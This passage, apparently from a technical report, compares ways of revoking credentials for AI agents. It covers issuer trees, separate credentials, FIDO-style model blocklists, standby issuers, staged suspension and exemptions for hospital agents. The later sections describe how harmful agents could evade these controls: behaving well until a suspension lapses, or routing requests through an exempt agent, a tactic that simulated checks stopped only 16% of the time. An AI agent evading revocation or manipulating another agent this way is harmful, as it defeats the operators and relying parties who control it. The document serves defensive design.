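Putting versions at the top of the hierarchy requires fewer revocations as long as platform faults are less than 9.75 times as common as version faults. In general, the attribute with fewer values should go at the top, unless faults in the other attribute are much more common.

The number of revocations matters less than who has to make them, since software can publish 40 entries almost as fast as one. With platforms on top, each of the 40 platforms has to revoke its own issuer for the dangerous version. Some will be slow, and one that earns most of its income from that version may refuse. With versions on top, the root can stop a version by itself, but up to five developers may have to cooperate to stop a dishonest platform. In either case, a relying party can distrust the issuers itself if it knows which ones they are.

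### Keeping attributes out of the tree

#### One credential for each attribute

The two-credential arrangement for APKI can be applied here by giving each agent one credential from its platform and one for its model version. There is then no need to choose whether platform or version comes first in the hierarchy. The 40 platforms and five versions need 45 issuers instead of more than 200, and one revocation can stop all the agents on any platform or of any version.

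Both credentials must name the same agent key. Otherwise, an operator whose agent runs a withdrawn model version could pair that agent's platform credential with a model credential from another agent that runs a permitted version.

The tree has one advantage when the only problem is that one platform has configured one version badly. In a tree, the ten affected agents have their own issuer, so revoking it stops only them. With separate credentials, no single revocation can stop just those ten. Revoking the platform's issuer would stop 50 agents, and revoking the version's issuer would stop 400.

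#### Attributes in the token, with no root

ATI has no root. Nguyen and Husain justify this by arguing that a hierarchy's main security purpose is to make each issuer vouch only for its own organisation, which relying parties can enforce directly by comparing the issuer's name with the agent's organisation. In their simulation, attacks in which an issuer vouched for another organisation's agent failed in 75% of trials without any checks, and always failed once the software made this comparison.

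In their software package, an agent's token can list its model, its tools and a hash of its standing instructions. A relying party could write a rule to refuse agents based on any of these, such as agents that use a tool with a known flaw. Adding tools to a tree of issuers would be much harder, because if each of the 200 combinations came with ten possible tool versions, the bottom level would need 2,000 issuers.

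The drawback is that 500 relying parties would each have to add a rule to stop one version. Those that heard late, or decided the danger was exaggerated, would go on accepting that version.

### Blocking by model in FIDO security keys

A shared list can solve that problem without an issuer for every version. Websites already use one for security keys, which are devices that hold private keys for logging in. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2026), a specification from the industry association that develops these login standards, describes a signed file with an entry for each model of key. When someone registers a key with a website, the website can use the file like this:

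1. The website sends the key a challenge.
2. The key's reply names its model. According to FIDO Alliance (2021), the reply may also carry a signature made with an attestation key, which the manufacturer has put in the device.
3. The website looks up the model in its copy of the file.
4. It uses the manufacturer's certificate in that entry to verify the signature, and reads the model's current status.
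5. It accepts or refuses the registration under its own policy.

One new entry in the file can therefore block a model at every website that follows the list, whoever owns the keys. Websites don't have to follow it, but some login software applies it for them. Shibboleth can limit registration to listed models that haven't been revoked. Janssen Project's *Trust Diagnostics* describes an error code for models marked on the list as revoked, compromised or uncertified.

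The file distinguishes several kinds of problem, most of which have a counterpart for AI models.

| Status | Meaning for a security key | Possible meaning for a model version |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked | The Alliance has decided that nobody should trust it, for example because of a deliberate backdoor | The list's keeper considers the version dangerous |
| Retired | The manufacturer no longer wants websites to accept it | The developer has replaced the version |
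| Attestation key compromise | Somebody may be able to pass off another device as this model | Somebody may be able to sign false claims to run this version |
| Update available | New firmware is meant to fix the reported problems | The developer has fixed the model or its safeguards |

A status report can also cover a single firmware version or batch of devices instead of a whole model. If a fix is for a severe problem, the version number in the entry must go up so that a website can tell repaired keys from vulnerable ones. A list of AI models would need a version number that changes with the safeguards as well as the weights, as the Fable 5 case showed.

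The FIDO Alliance recently announced a new status, "retired", in *Enhancing Compliance and User Experience with Major Updates*. Under the specification, servers should ignore any status they don't recognise, so a website with old software may keep accepting a retired key. Whoever keeps a list for agents should therefore define "suspended" from the start, because many relying parties would ignore the status if it were added during an emergency.

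#### Why the list blocks models instead of individual keys

Many security keys can share one attestation certificate, which protects their owners' privacy. If each key had its own certificate, two websites could recognise the same person by comparing certificates. A shared certificate reveals only the key's model or batch.

The drawback is that websites can't easily warn one another about one bad device. The specification does provide a list of individual rogue keys for a type of attestation that hides which device made a signature. But a website can recognise a device on that list only by testing the signature against the device's secret key, so somebody must first have obtained that key. In most cases, the practical choice is to block the whole batch or model, including the harmless devices.

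The same trade-off applies to agents. A bank already knows whose account an agent is using, so it gains nothing from anonymity and should ask for an individual credential. But if a personal assistant used a unique credential to browse shops and health websites, those sites could build a joint record of its owner's visits. Sharing one credential among 1,000 assistants would prevent this, but revoking it because of one harmful assistant would also cut off 999 harmless ones. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge a related weakness in ATI, whose certificates and logs may expose which organisations deal with each other.

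#### Where the comparison with agents fails

A security key's model never changes, so a website can check it once, at registration. But an agent can change models between requests, so a bank would have to check the model at least every time the agent renewed its credential, and preferably with every payment.

The check at registration also doesn't affect keys registered earlier. A contributor to *MDS Validations during Authentication*, a discussion among developers, explains that websites should fetch the file about once a day and record the model of every key they accept. If the file later marks a model as compromised, the website can use these records to find and revoke its keys. Without them, a website could block new keys of that model but not revoke the existing ones.

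The evidence is also weaker for agents, because an operator controls its own agent's software, whereas the attestation key is inside a device that the manufacturer built. For now, a list of dangerous versions would mainly stop agents whose operators label them honestly.

#### Comparing the arrangements

The table assumes the same 40 platforms and five versions.

| Arrangement | Issuers, not counting a root | To stop one version | To stop one platform |
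|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with platforms on top | 240 | 40 revocations | 1 revocation |
| Tree with versions on top | 205 | 1 revocation | 5 revocations |
| Separate credentials | 45 | 1 revocation | 1 revocation |
| Flat federation, with the version in the token | 40 | A rule at every relying party | A rule at every relying party |
| Platform issuers and a shared list of versions | 40 | 1 list entry | 1 revocation |

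Separate credentials are probably the best choice for hosted models, because the provider knows which version it is running and could issue the model credential itself. For models that anyone can host, no issuer knows which version is running, and a shared list takes less work to set up and is about as reliable. A tree is a good choice if one attribute matters far more than the others, as the operator does when most problems come from stolen keys or careless staff.

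### Standby issuers

In the example with ten harmful agents, cutting the replacement time from 24 hours to four changed the right decision. A standby issuer is one way to shorten the replacement time. The root certifies a second intermediate issuer in advance, and the platform keeps that issuer's signing key offline until relying parties have to stop accepting the main issuer. APKI lets an organisation run several issuers, so it could hold one in reserve.

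Relying parties need to know about the standby issuer before the emergency. APKI partners may use a cached trust bundle for a day, so a partner that had not yet seen the new issuer could refuse its credentials for up to 24 hours. If the bundle already lists the standby, agents can return as soon as they have new credentials. Listing it early also gives a thief a reason to steal its key, but such a theft would be easy to notice because a standby should sign nothing until the platform activates it. Any earlier certificate in the public logs means somebody has misused the standby.

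The standby's key also needs separate protection, or an intruder like DigiNotar's could reach both issuers.

#### How a harmful agent could return

If the standby automatically issues a new credential to everyone who held an old one, the ten harmful agents will get theirs along with the 1,990 harmless ones. The platform has to decide what an agent must prove first, and that depends on what went wrong:

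- If a thief stole the main issuer's key, the platform should issue replacements only to agents in its own customer records. The forged agents won't be there.
- If thieves stole individual agents' keys, a request signed with an old key proves nothing. The operator has to confirm it some other way and create a new key.
- If the model version is at fault, each agent must show that it has moved to another version. A new credential from a new issuer does nothing to make the old version safe.

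With four-hour replacements, revoking the class saved $140,800 compared with searching for the ten agents. If five of the ten got new credentials and investigators again needed six hours to find them, those five would steal $150,000, more than the revocation had saved. The check therefore has to catch at least six of the ten for the revocation to save money.

A thorough check also takes time. If a person needs five minutes for each agent, checking 1,990 of them takes about 166 hours, so the platform would need 42 people to finish in four hours. It could instead let software approve agents with little power, such as those that only read invoices, and have its staff check those that can send money.

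### Suspending in stages

An issuer that is unsure which agents are harmful can start with a mild restriction and tighten it as evidence arrives. Microsoft's controls let an administrator choose how many agents to disable, from one to every agent in a tenant. A relying party can also vary how much the agents may do.

Sharif's draft has a scale that would suit this. Agents with a trust score of 80 or more may do financial work, while those with 20 to 39 may only read, inside a sandbox. If the bank subtracted 50 points from every agent on a suspect version, an agent with a score of 80 would drop to 30 and could still read invoices but not pay them. To single out one version, the bank would have to rely on the provenance field, despite its weaknesses.

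One possible sequence would be:

1. At the first credible report, relying parties stop payments by the suspect class but let its agents read.
2. If the report still looks credible after half an hour, the issuer suspends the class.
3. Investigators clear agents in small groups, and the issuer lifts the suspension for each group.
4. The issuer revokes whatever is left.

In step 3, the issuer needs a way to suspend or restore part of a class. It can do that if the class contains smaller classes, or if relying parties also check individual credentials. If it can only suspend the whole class, it can't restore one harmless agent without restoring every other agent in the class.

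Estonia knew of no misuse, so it could let people renew before it suspended the rest. When agents are already stealing, the suspension should come first.

A patient attacker can exploit a staged response. If suspensions usually end after half an hour without further evidence, a harmful agent can behave well for an hour and then resume. Investigators should therefore clear an agent because they have found the cause, such as a stolen key that the agent did not use, and not just because it has stopped misbehaving. The read-only stage also doesn't protect against an agent whose purpose is to copy data.

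### Exemptions for critical users

A few valuable agents can make revoking a whole class cost more than it saves. Suppose 20 harmless agents in the class of 2,000 order medicines for hospitals and are worth $2,000 an hour each. If replacing each agent takes four hours, stopping these 20 costs $160,000 and stopping the other 1,970 harmless agents costs $157,600. The total, $317,600, is more than the ten harmful agents would steal. If the issuer exempts the 20, the cost falls to $157,600, which is less than the harmful agents would steal.

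As in the Symantec case, the exemption is much easier to apply if the hospitals' agents already have their own issuer with its own key.

But the issuer may be wrong about the 20. If the ten harmful agents are equally likely to be anywhere in the class, the chance that at least one is exempt is about 10%. An attacker can raise that chance by applying for critical status months ahead, or by breaking into a hospital because its agents are exempt. The exempt issuer should stop accepting new agents before anyone announces the revocation, or harmful agents will try to move to it. Relying parties could enforce this by refusing any certificate from that issuer whose log timestamp is later than a chosen time.

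A blocked agent can also work through an exempt one. It might ask the hospital's agent to order goods or change a supplier's bank details, and the hospital's agent would make the request with its own valid credential. Nguyen and Husain tested a similar case, in which one organisation's agent asked another's to change its own records without permission. The identity, trust and attestation checks stopped only 16% of the attempts. Adding a rule against changes requested by another organisation raised that to 71%. An exempt agent should therefore refuse instructions from any agent whose credential would fail.

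If the fault is in the model version, the exempt hospitals' agents still have it. Relying parties can reduce the damage by restricting what those agents may do. Sharif's draft includes per-payment and per-period spending limits in each certificate and requires relying parties to enforce them. If the certificates limited each of the 20 agents to $500 a day, together they could spend at most $10,000 a day at any one bank, even if all of them turned harmful. But each bank sees only the payments it handles, so an agent with accounts at three banks could spend $1,500 a day.
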